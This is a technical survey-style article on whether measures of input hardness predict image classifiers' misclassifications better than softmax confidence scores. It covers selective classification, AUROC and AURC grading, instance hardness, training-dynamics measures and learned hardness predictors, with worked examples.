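# Input hardness as a fault signal for classifiers: does it predict errors better than confidence?

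## Classification faults, confidence scores and how fault detectors are graded

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and fault detection is the task of working out, while the classifier is in use, which of its answers are probably wrong. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and automobile. The network labelled 9,292 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, or about 93%. It mislabelled the other 708, and the labels alone give no hint of which photographs those are. Whoever builds a system around this network needs a second decision for every photograph: accept the label, or pass the photograph to a person or a slower model. A radiology triage tool and an inspection camera face the same choice, to take two examples from Kalita and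 Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*

A fault here is a wrong classification of a single input by a classifier whose hardware and code are working as designed, so a dead camera or a software bug does not count. Automated-driving engineers call the run-time check for such faults introspection. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman explain in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that a separate word is useful because a sensor fails when it malfunctions or the weather is bad, whereas a neural network can fail simply because its training data contained nothing like the input. An introspection system can read the raw sensor data, the network's intermediate values, its final output or a mixture of these. When the system detects an error, the vehicle can carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre or hand control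 back to the driver.

The simplest response to a suspected fault is to abstain, or withhold the answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the standard form. A selective classifier combines a classifier with a score g(x) that should be high when the prediction for input x is right. The designer fixes a threshold τ, and the system outputs the predicted class if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise.

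How a system should respond when its classifier withholds an answer depends on the application. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues describe a car that checks a doubtful road sign against GPS data or alerts the driver. In a railway system, several withheld answers in a row can trigger a safe stop, while an aerospace system has to keep operating without the answer. Abstaining also makes a classifier less useful, and one that always abstains is useless even though it is never wrong.

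A fault detector's score is usually a confidence score, which measures how strongly a particular network favoured the class it picked. The alternative is hardness, an estimate of how likely classifiers are to get the input wrong. A blurred photograph of a dog with a catlike face may be hard even if a given network labels it with great confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) accepts as a candidate any function meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions, wherever the score comes from. The same tests therefore apply to both signals. The dispute is over whether hardness predicts faults better than confidence does, repeats what confidence already shows, or adds something only under certain conditions.

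### From logits to confidence scores

A neural network classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the network predicts cat.

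Several confidence scores need nothing beyond these numbers. The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the probability of the predicted class. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. In symbols, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ for the largest and second-largest logits:

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k \qquad \text{margin} = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

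The photograph has an MSP of 0.665, a margin of 1 and an entropy of 0.83. With three classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so a detector reverses its sign.

The scores can disagree. If the bird logit rises from 0 to 1, the margin stays at 1 because it ignores every class below the runner-up, but the MSP falls to 0.576 and the entropy rises to 0.98. Such differences may hardly matter on a well-trained network. Gogulapati found that MSP and entropy ranked the 10,000 test photographs in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation of 1.000 after rounding. All three scores come from a single run of the network and need almost no extra computation, and Kalita and Singh describe them as difficult to outperform at detecting misclassifications.

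There is also a theoretical argument for MSP, which *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) traces to work by Chow in 1970. If the softmax probabilities were the true probabilities of each class given the input, MSP would be the best score for keeping the error rate down. One minus the MSP would be exactly the chance of a fault, and a hardness estimate made from the same photograph could add nothing. Any advantage for hardness must therefore come from differences between a real network's softmax probabilities and the true ones.

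A network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) overstates the chance that its prediction is correct. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which established MSP as the baseline for error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, their network's wrong predictions had a mean MSP of 80%. They attribute such values partly to the exponential in the softmax, which can turn a small increase in one logit into a large change in the probabilities. Gogulapati's network was also overconfident. Its mean MSP on 1,000 held-out photographs was 98.1%, but it labelled only 92.4% of them correctly.

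Hendrycks and Gimpel still recommended MSP because wrong predictions tend to have lower values than correct ones. A detector needs only that difference, even though an MSP of 0.80 means little in isolation. Rejecting low-confidence predictions is older than their paper. Cattelan and Silva point to a 1990 system by LeCun and colleagues that relied on the logit margin, which seems to be the earliest real-world use of this practice with such a score.

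### Grading a fault detector

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a fault detector. One that never flagged a fault would be correct on 93% of the photographs in Gogulapati's test set but would catch no faults. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

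For example, a classifier might make six predictions. Four are correct, with confidence 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.90 and 0.55. Pairing every correct prediction with every wrong one gives eight pairs, and a pair is in order if the correct prediction has the higher confidence. The error at 0.55 is below all four correct predictions, so its four pairs are in order. The error at 0.90 is below only 0.99 and 0.95, which adds two more. Six of the eight pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

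A designer usually wants to know something more practical, namely how many errors get through if the system accepts a given share of the predictions. That share is the coverage. The error rate among the accepted predictions is the selective risk. Accepting the six predictions in order of confidence gives:

| Predictions accepted | Latest one admitted | Errors so far | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
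| 1 | 0.99, correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95, correct | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90, wrong | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.80, correct | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.60, correct | 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.55, wrong | 2 | 1/3 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. Accepting the three most confident predictions gives an error rate of 1/3, and accepting the top five gives 1/5. The stricter threshold has the higher error rate here because the one confident error makes up a larger share of the smaller set.

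The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in a single number, and lower is better. On a finite sample, it is the average of the error rates in the last column, here 0.186. A perfect order would put both errors at the bottom and score 0.089. It could not score zero because the average includes the case where the system accepts every input, including the two errors.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite the AURC as a weighted sum over the individual errors. Of the 0.186, the error at 0.90 confidence contributes 0.158 and the error at 0.55 contributes 0.028, because the first is among the accepted predictions at four of the six steps and the second only at the last. This heavy penalty on confident errors suits many applications, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider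 it excessive in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

Cattelan and Silva note that the AUROC does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, while the AURC reflects both accuracy and the quality of the ranking. Doubling each wrong prediction in the example gives two errors at 0.90 and two at 0.55. Twelve of the sixteen pairs are then in the proper order, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but the AURC rises from 0.186 to 0.312.

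A highly accurate classifier can still rank its predictions poorly. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Cattelan and Silva plot the risk-coverage curve of a classifier called EfficientNet-V2-XL, with MSP as its confidence score. Its error rate never drops below 5%, however many predictions the system rejects, and at low coverage it rises as the system becomes more selective. Another model, ViT-L/16-384, reaches a 2% error rate at 61.9% coverage. When they computed a different confidence score from EfficientNet's same logits, without retraining the model, it reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. A poor result for MSP is therefore weak evidence that the network's output contains no better signal.

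Calibration is separate from how the confidence scores order the predictions. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with probability 0.9 are wrong one time in ten. Squaring all six confidence values in the example would change their calibration but not their order. Rabanser and Papernot show that calibration methods that only rescale the scores do little for selective classification, because they rarely change which predictions the system accepts first.

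A designer also has to choose a threshold, and neither the AUROC nor the AURC provides one. Gogulapati chose it using a separate set of 1,000 labelled photographs and a target of at most 5% errors among accepted predictions. For each candidate threshold, he counted the accepted photographs and the errors among them, then computed a statistical upper bound on the true error rate. He kept the threshold that accepted the most photographs with a bound under 5%. For MSP, that threshold accepted 845 of the 1,000 photographs with 15 errors, which gave a bound of 4.04%. On the test set, it accepted 84.8% of the photographs, and 2.06% of those were wrong. With only 250 labelled photographs, the bound was looser and coverage fell to 70.8%. The guarantee holds only if the photographs classified in use come from the same source as the labelled ones.

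By these measures MSP is a good detector with plenty left to catch. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured AUROCs of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 0.82 for a simple classifier of film reviews. Gogulapati's figure for CIFAR-10, from a single training run, is 0.923, with an AURC of 0.0086. Zoppi and colleagues sort the outcomes of abstention into a two-by-two table, and the same layout shows what happens when the 1,000 photographs with the lowest MSP go to a person:

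| | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,717 | 283 |
| Sent to a person | 575 | 425 |

The person sees 425 of the 708 faults, along with 575 photographs that the network labelled correctly. The other 283 faults are accepted as correct, and eight of them are in the half of the test set where the network was most confident. A perfect ranking would have put all 708 faults in the batch of 1,000, and a hardness signal would improve on MSP here if it put more than 425 there.

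## What it means for an input to be hard

An input can be hard for several unrelated reasons. Two classes can overlap. For example, some small dogs look just like cats in CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. The label can be ambiguous or wrong, as when an annotator records a truck as an automobile. The example can be rare, such as a cat seen from directly above in a collection where most cats face the camera. The image can also be noisy, blurred or pixelated.

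Each cause needs a different response. Someone who receives a noisy photograph can take a better one, and a network can learn an unusual view from more examples of it. Neither step helps with true overlap between classes, where even a perfect classifier would sometimes be wrong. If the label is wrong, there may be no fault at all, because the network's answer may be correct and counted as an error only because it differs from the label.

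Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, sort hard examples by their effect on two probabilities. P(x) is how often an input like x occurs, and P(y|x) is the chance of each label y given that input. Mislabelling distorts P(y|x) but not P(x). Noise, pixelation and altered texture shift P(x) without changing the correct label. Seedat and colleagues call such inputs near out-of-distribution, and unrelated inputs, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits, far out-of-distribution. Atypical examples are rare but still belong to the data, so their P(x) is small but not zero. The scheme has no separate category for overlapping classes.

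In uniform mislabelling, every wrong class is equally likely, as when an annotator picks wrong labels at random. In asymmetric mislabelling, the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class. In instance-dependent mislabelling, it also depends on the particular image, as when a handwritten 1 looks like a 7. If mislabelling is uniform, no score computed from the image can predict which labels are wrong, because nothing in the image affects whether its label is wrong.

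### Instance hardness

The most direct way to measure hardness is to count failures and leave the causes for later. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, in *An Empirical Study of Instance Hardness*, define the hardness of an instance x as the share of N learning algorithms that misclassify it:

$$\text{IH}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{incorrect}(LA_i, x)$$

Here incorrect(LAᵢ, x) is 1 if the i-th algorithm gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The nine algorithms include a decision tree, a support vector machine and a small neural network, and an instance that three of the nine get wrong has a hardness of 0.33. Each algorithm trained on nine tenths of a data set and classified the remaining tenth, in rotation, so no classifier had trained on the instance it was classifying. The share of algorithms that get an instance wrong is its population difficulty, a quantity that also appears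 in the theory of fault-tolerant systems.

A later paper by the same three researchers derives a more general version. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, begin with a single trained classifier h and define hardness as 1 − p(y|x, h), or one minus the probability that h gives to the true label y. Ideally, they would average this over all possible classifiers, weighting each by how plausible it is given the training data t. Since nobody can do that, they average over a chosen set L of learning algorithms with equal weights:

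$$\text{IH}_L(x, y) = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{j=1}^{|L|} p(y \mid x, g_j(t, \alpha))$$

The term gⱼ(t, α) is the classifier that algorithm j produces from the training data with settings α. Suppose there are two classes, and three classifiers assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the true class. The average is 0.6, so the hardness is 0.4. If we replace each probability with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula again gives the fraction of classifiers that fail, which is 1/3 here.

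An instance's hardness depends on which algorithms are used to measure it. If every conceivable classifier counted equally, all instances would have the same hardness, a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. Smith and colleagues therefore started with 20 common algorithms, grouped those that tended to make the same predictions, and took one from each group.

Both papers cover more than 190,000 instances from 64 data sets, 57 of them from the public UCI repository. In the earlier paper, all nine algorithms misclassified the same 5% of instances in the UCI data sets, and at least half misclassified the same 17%, averaged so that large data sets do not dominate. On the other seven data sets, the figures were 7% and 25%. The later paper used a partly different set of nine algorithms, and its figures were 2.3% and 17.5%. Part of the drop from 5% to 2.3% may come from a stricter count, because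 the later study repeated each test five times with different splits of the data. The number of instances that every classifier gets wrong depends heavily on how researchers choose and test the classifiers.

### Disagreeing neighbours

Instance hardness shows that an input is hard but not why. Smith and colleagues looked for reasons with a set of cheaper measures, of which k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN) was the most informative. It is the share of an instance's k nearest neighbours that belong to another class:

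$$\text{kDN}(x) = \frac{|\{z \in \text{kNN}(x) : t(z) \neq t(x)\}|}{k}$$

In this formula, kNN(x) is the set of the k nearest neighbours and t(x) is the true class of x. If three of an instance's five nearest neighbours belong to another class, its kDN is 0.6. A high value suggests that the instance lies where classes overlap.

Overlap was the main source of hardness in these data sets. In the earlier paper, Smith and colleagues combined kDN with related measures to sort instances by degree of overlap. On the UCI data, the algorithms misclassified 83.0% of instances with high overlap, 35.0% of those with low overlap and 3.4% of those with none. Belonging to a small class made little difference for instances with no overlap, where the error rate was 3.8%, but raised the error rate to 88.2% for those with high overlap.

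These results need some caution because kDN and the error count use the same labels. If an annotator mislabels an instance surrounded by others of its true class, its neighbours will disagree with it and every sensible classifier will appear to get it wrong. Some of the measured overlap may therefore be label error. The correlation between kDN and instance hardness was also weaker on new data, falling from 0.85 on the UCI data sets used to develop the measures to 0.64 on the seven others.

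For fault detection, the errors of one classifier matter more than the average over nine. In the later paper, kDN had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the share of algorithms that failed, but only 0.67 with the neural network's failures. The correlation for each of the nine algorithms ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. An average over many classifiers is less noisy and so easier to predict, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, a measure that finds generally hard inputs well can be noticeably worse at finding one network's errors.

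Two examples in the later paper show that a hardness score alone can leave the cause unclear. An instance in the colon data set had a hardness of 0.84, and one in the ar1 data set had 0.91. Most of each instance's neighbours shared its label, with kDN values of 0.46 and 0.37. Smith and colleagues found several possible reasons for each failure, but no measure strongly indicated any one of them. By contrast, an instance in a yeast data set had a kDN of 0.98 and was plainly a case of overlap.

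### Measures taken during training

Neural network training provides another source of evidence because networks learn gradually, over many passes through the training data. Researchers can save the network at T checkpoints and compare how it handles an example x with true label y at each one. The definitions of learning speed and prediction depth below follow *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, May 2026), a study of tissue images. The appendix to *Dissecting Sample Hardness* gives formulas for the other four measures.

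**Learning speed** is the share of checkpoints at which the network's prediction ŷₜ is correct:

$$\text{LS}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t(x) = y]$$

The network gets easy examples right early and keeps getting them right, so a low value means that the example is hard.

**Forgetting events** are the times the network goes from a correct prediction to a wrong one:

$$F(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t(x) = y \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_{t+1}(x) \neq y]$$

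An example that the network repeatedly learns and then forgets probably does not fit the patterns it has learned from the other examples. If the network's predictions for an example at five checkpoints are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the example's learning speed is 0.6, because three of the five are right, and it has one forgetting event, the change from right to wrong.

**Area under the margin (AUM)** is the average gap between the logit of the true class and the largest logit of any other class:

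$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

A low or negative value means that, for much of training, the network preferred some other class or barely preferred the true one.

**EL2N** is the length of the error vector, the difference between the network's probabilities and the correct answer:

$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \lVert p_t(x) - e_y \rVert_2$$

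The vector e_y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, so a high value means the predicted probabilities are far from the correct ones. Researchers may average this value over several checkpoints or training runs.

**Variance of gradients (VoG)** measures how much the network's sensitivity to each pixel changes during training:

$$\text{VoG}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(g_{t,j}-\bar{g}_j\right)^2}$$

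Here n is the number of pixels, g_{t,j} is the gradient for pixel j at checkpoint t, and ḡ_j is its average over the checkpoints. A high value means the network keeps changing which parts of the image matter. Despite the name, this formula takes the square root of each variance.

**Prediction depth** is the earliest layer at which the network's internal values are enough to classify the example correctly:

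$$D(x,y) = \min\{\ell : \text{kNN}_\ell(x) = y\}$$

A hard example must pass through more of the network's layers before its nearest neighbours among the training examples have the right label. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds these neighbours by comparing the example's internal values at each layer with those of the training examples. Oh and colleagues use 25 neighbours and check six layers.

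Some of these measures are closely related to confidence scores. Unlike confidence scores, they use the true label, so they can distinguish a confident correct answer from a confident mistake. Take the photograph from the previous section, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird. If it shows a cat, the margin in the AUM formula is 1, the same as the logit margin, but if it shows a dog, the margin is −1. EL2N likewise rises from 0.42 to 1.01 when the true label changes from cat to dog, although the network's output is identical.

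### Measures based on people

People can also supply measures of difficulty. One is viewing time, the shortest time an image must be on screen for viewers to identify it correctly. An image that people recognize after a brief flash is easy, and one that takes several seconds is hard. Another is annotator disagreement, which is simpler to collect when several people have labelled the same image. If six out of ten annotators choose cat and four choose dog, 40% disagree with the majority, and the entropy of their votes is 0.67 nats.

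Disagreement is particularly useful for finding ambiguous images because it shows which classes people confuse. It is less useful for finding a mistake in a label that only one person assigned. Human measures also require a task that people can do by eye. The tissue images in Oh and colleagues' study include ten-channel infrared pictures, which human observers find unintuitive. Asking ten people about every new photograph would also make the classifier largely unnecessary.

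### How far the measures agree

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested whether different measures rate the same examples as hard. They trained a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10 forty times and computed measures including AUM, forgetting, EL2N and VoG for the training photographs. The measures generally correlated well with one another. A single principal component, in effect a common scale from easy to hard, captured most of the variation.

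The position of any one photograph on that scale is much less certain. Kwok and colleagues averaged each measure over five training runs, then over five others. Between the two sets of runs, the typical photograph's rank shifted by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3 to 10%), depending on the measure. When they divided the photographs into an easy half and a hard half, 5 to 20% switched halves. The scores of hard examples also varied more from run to run than those of easy ones, which makes hard examples more difficult to identify reliably.

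*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports similar instability in fine-tuned image classifiers (ones trained further for a new task). The fitted rate at which the network forgot each example correlated only moderately between two runs with different random seeds, at about 0.37 to 0.59. The paper describes this rate as a poor estimate of decay, so the correlations may not apply to simpler counts of forgetting events.

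The measures may not agree on every task either. *Diversity Without Labels* (2026) compares its method for choosing training data with AUM, EL2N and forgetting scores on several data sets. It leaves one data set, in which a network labels the parts of street scenes, out of this comparison because the three scores disagree there.

### Which kinds of hard example each measure detects

Measures that all rank examples from easy to hard may still miss some kinds of hard example. Seedat and colleagues point out that earlier studies often showed only a few flagged images, or an improvement in accuracy after removing the flagged examples. Those that measured detection directly often tested only uniform mislabelling. Seedat and colleagues built the Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT), presented at ICLR 2024, to compare 13 measures on eight kinds of hardness.

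H-CAT creates hard examples by altering some of the images in a dataset. It changes their labels, adds noise, replaces them with unrelated images, or shifts and enlarges them so that the view is unusual. It then tests how well each measure ranks the altered images as the hardest in the whole set. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, where fewer than 0.5% of the original labels are wrong. ImageNet would have been less suitable because more than 5% of its labels are wrong, so the researchers could not have controlled the number of hard examples. In total, they ran more than 14,000 combinations of measure, dataset, network and type of hardness.

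Images with wrong labels chosen uniformly at random and unrelated images were much easier to detect than atypical images or those with plausible wrong labels. The best general-purpose measures were AUM and two related methods, Data Maps and Data-IQ, which average the network's probability for the true label during training. GraNd, a measure based on the size of the gradients, did well when few examples were hard but did worse than simpler measures as their share increased. Nearly all the measures became less reliable as the share of hard examples approached half.

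Prototypicality measures the distance between an example and the centre of its labelled class in the network's internal values. It was very good at finding plausible wrong labels. Seedat and colleagues otherwise recommend it mainly for detecting changes in the images themselves. They give the same advice for ALLSH, another distance-based measure, which compares the network's output for an image with its output for an altered copy. Differences between measures of the same type were not statistically significant, so the choice of type matters more than the choice of measure within it.

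These findings are compatible with the common scale that Kwok and colleagues found. Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs include few wrong labels or unrelated images, so measures can agree on most of them and still differ on the unusual inputs that H-CAT adds. A deployed classifier may receive many such inputs. Designers can use H-CAT to find which measure suits a known kind of hardness, but not to identify which kind is present in a new data set.

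The success of AUM, Data Maps and Data-IQ also makes the distinction between hardness and confidence less clear. All three use the same outputs as confidence scores, but they take these outputs during training and compare them with the true label. Agreement, another of the 13 measures, is MSP with more than one network, since it averages the largest class probability over several models.

### A composite score for tissue images

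No single measure detects everything, so one option is to combine several. Oh and colleagues used the six training-based measures defined above and added the distance from an example to the nearest class centre in the network's internal values. They recorded the measures that depend on training history at ten checkpoints and reversed those for which a low value means a hard input. They then rescaled all seven to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

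Oh and colleagues used 9,639 image tiles of prostate tissue from 14 patients, and 31% of the tiles contained tumour. Each tile came as a ten-channel infrared image and as a colour image of the same tissue after staining, the form that pathologists normally use. Networks trained on the stained images labelled 83.9% of test tiles correctly, compared with 76.4% for networks trained on the infrared images. The infrared images did contain the necessary information, because a classifier reached 83.2% when trained on artificial stained images that another network had generated from them.

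The composite score helped explain the difference. On easy training tiles, both kinds of network relied heavily on colour and coarse structure. On harder ones, networks trained on stained images relied more on texture and fine detail, while infrared networks continued to rely on colour. Removing the hardest 5% of training tiles raised the infrared networks' test accuracy by 2.36 percentage points but had little effect on the others. Oh and colleagues conclude that the infrared networks handled hard tiles by learning misleading patterns that did not carry over to new patients.

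Part of that gain may instead have come from removing mislabelled tiles, which also get high composite scores. The labels came from the stained images, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the networks trained on those images. The average cannot separate the two explanations, because a tile with a wrong label and a tile with an unusual tumour can have the same score.

It is also unclear how much averaging seven measures improves on using one good measure. Oh and colleagues argue that each measure reflects a different aspect of difficulty and that relying on one could single out a particular subgroup of tiles. Kwok and colleagues found that, beyond a common scale, the measures varied independently, and that linear combinations could not make the rankings more consistent. Their analysis did not include prediction depth or distance to the nearest class centre, so the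 question remains open for this composite.

The tissue study uses hardness to diagnose a network after training. It scores training tiles with known labels, so its findings are not evidence that hardness can flag errors on new tiles.

### What each measure requires

A running system does not have the true label. A new photograph also has no training history, although a designer could save the checkpoints and run the photograph through each of them, which would take extra storage and computation. Replacing the true label with the predicted one makes some formulas usable but changes what they measure. The table lists what is needed to compute each measure as defined here.

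| Measure | True label of the input | Training history | Many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance hardness | Yes | No | Yes |
| k-disagreeing neighbours | Yes | No | No |
| Learning speed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forgetting events | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUM | Yes | Yes | No |
| EL2N | Yes | One or more checkpoints | No, but averaging over runs is common |
| Variance of gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prediction depth | Yes | No | No |
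| Distance to the labelled class centre | Yes | No | No |
| Distance to the nearest class centre | No | No | No |
| ALLSH | No | No | No |
| Agreement | No | No | Yes |
| Viewing time | Yes | No | No, but it needs human viewers |
| Annotator disagreement | No | No | No, but it needs several annotators |

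## The case for judging the input instead of the classifier's output

Most measures of hardness need the true label, which a running system does not have. Researchers can instead train a second model, called a hardness predictor, to estimate from the input alone whether the classifier will fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) argued for this approach in computer vision in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*.

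Zhang and colleagues' central claim is that recognizing a difficult picture can be easier than interpreting it. A classifier may be unable to tell whether a dark, blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog, but another program can still detect that the photograph is dark and blurred. The classifier's confidence may not reflect this difficulty. Standard training rewards a classifier for correct labels, not for low confidence on the inputs it gets wrong, and Zhang and colleagues note that the resulting classifiers tend to be overconfident. A classifier that mistakes a dog in a dark photograph for a cat may therefore give "cat" a high probability.

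They also list practical advantages. Each kind of vision system needs its own confidence score, and some have no natural one, but the same method of judging the input works for all of them. A hardness predictor can reject an input before the main system runs, which saves time if that system is slow. Someone who buys a vision system can also train a hardness predictor on their own pictures, where the system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

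*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applies the argument to robots. An engineer can write tests for a few known problems, such as overexposure or motion blur, but cannot anticipate everything a robot will meet outdoors. A model trained on recorded failures might detect problems that nobody thought to test for. Fingerprint recognition already used a similar approach, defining a print's "quality" as how well the matching software is likely to perform on it.

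### Building a hardness predictor

The basic method has four steps:

1. Run the finished classifier on labelled inputs that it did not train on.
2. Record whether it got each one wrong.
3. Train a second model to predict these errors from the inputs.
4. Use more labelled inputs to choose a threshold, and reject any new input that scores above it.

In symbols, let eᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets input xᵢ wrong and 0 if it gets xᵢ right, and let s(x) be the second model's score, between 0 and 1. A common way to train the second model is to minimize

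$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[e_i \log s(x_i) + (1-e_i)\log(1-s(x_i))\right]$$

With enough data, s(x) then approximates the probability of a fault on x. The true labels are needed only in training, to compute the values of eᵢ. When a system can be partly right, the second model can instead predict a quantity, such as the share of pixels it labels correctly.

A hardness predictor has to be trained on errors from held-out inputs because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. The network makes few errors on that data, and many of those may be due to wrong labels. A predictor trained on them would learn that almost no input is hard.

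An accurate classifier makes few errors on held-out inputs too. Half of Gogulapati's test set, or 5,000 photographs, would give a hardness predictor about 354 errors to learn from. A classifier with 99% accuracy would make only about 50 errors on that many photographs. To collect 1,000 errors, a designer would need around 14,000 labelled photographs for Gogulapati's network and 100,000 for the more accurate one. The errors also have different causes, such as blur, unusual angles and overlapping classes, so each cause may have only a few examples. The designer could have used the same labelled photographs to improve the classifier instead.

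One way to collect more errors is to repeat Smith and colleagues' rotation with copies of the classifier, so that each training input goes to a copy that did not train on it. But the copies' errors may differ from those of the classifier in use.

### When a second model can improve on the classifier's own estimate

Zhang and colleagues argue that in vision, information that predicts a classifier's errors often can't be used to build a better classifier. Some systems do not learn from data. Others have so many possible outputs that ruling one out does little to identify the right one. Even with two classes, a hardness predictor may show only that an answer is unreliable. For example, a greyscale photograph gives no good evidence about whether an object is red, so it helps to flag the classifier's answer but not to reverse it.

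Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, give a precise condition for when a second model can help. Take a classifier with two classes, dog and not dog, that gives "dog" a probability p. Its squared loss is (1 − p)² if the photograph shows a dog and p² if it does not. If p is the true probability, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is the classifier's own estimate of its loss. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

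$$p(1-p) + (q-p)(1-2p)$$

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on 400 photographs, and 360 of them do show dogs. It is calibrated on this set, and its own estimate of the loss is 0.09 for every photograph. But suppose all 300 bright photographs show dogs, while only 60 of the 100 dark ones do. The true expected loss is then 0.01 for the bright photographs and 0.33 for the dark ones. A second model that uses brightness can predict this difference, although the classifier's confidence is the same for all 400.

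This classifier is calibrated overall but fails at multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group that a given class of models can pick out. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a second model can improve on the classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the classifier fails in this way, and that the second model's predictions show where it fails. In their experiments, the second model's advantage grew as the classifier's multicalibration got worse. Rabanser and Papernot restate the result for the loss that matters in fault detection, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

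The theorem allows for a useful hardness predictor, but it also implies that the classifier could be repaired instead. If the designer lowered the probability of "dog" to 0.6 on dark photographs and raised it to 1 on bright ones, confidence alone would identify the photographs at risk of error. This repair may be impossible when another company owns the classifier. The hardness predictor may also have information that the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier built elsewhere but also has its patients' medical histories. In that case, the advantage comes from the histories, so it would not support the claim that the X-ray alone is a better guide to errors than the classifier's output.

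The second model in the theorem can use both the input and the classifier's probability. A strict hardness predictor uses only the input, so it has to compensate for working without the probability, which is already a good signal.

### Three vision systems

Zhang and colleagues called their hardness predictor ALERT. They described each picture with 14 general-purpose features, including colour, texture and edge direction, and trained a support vector machine on half the pictures to predict how well a vision system would do on the other half. They repeated this with ten random splits. They tested ALERT on vision systems for three tasks, which were labelling the pixels of images from a robot's camera and from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard photograph collection, finding the vanishing points in 301 indoor scenes, and estimating how memorable 2,222 pictures were.

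Zhang and colleagues compared ALERT with the system's own confidence score where it had a natural one. For the robot's images, this score was the entropy of the predicted label probabilities, averaged over all pixels. For vanishing points, it was the share of detected lines that did not fit the solution. They report that these scores "often" did better than ALERT, and that adding the two together did better than either. This supports combining the scores, but it is evidence against replacing confidence with a judgement of the input.

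They also measured the benefit of abstaining, with 1 point for a good output, −0.5 for a bad one and 0 for no output. They report that ALERT earned up to seven times as many points as always answering, but that gain is impossible under the settings they describe. They set the standard so that 65% of outputs were good, so always answering would earn 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per picture, and even a perfect detector would earn only 0.65.

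ALERT did beat confidence on most data sets in a different test, where classifiers had to detect attributes, such as stripes or sunglasses, in categories they had not trained on. But ALERT used those classifiers' outputs as its features instead of working from the raw picture. It had also trained on their errors in other categories that were new to them, an advantage the confidence score lacked.

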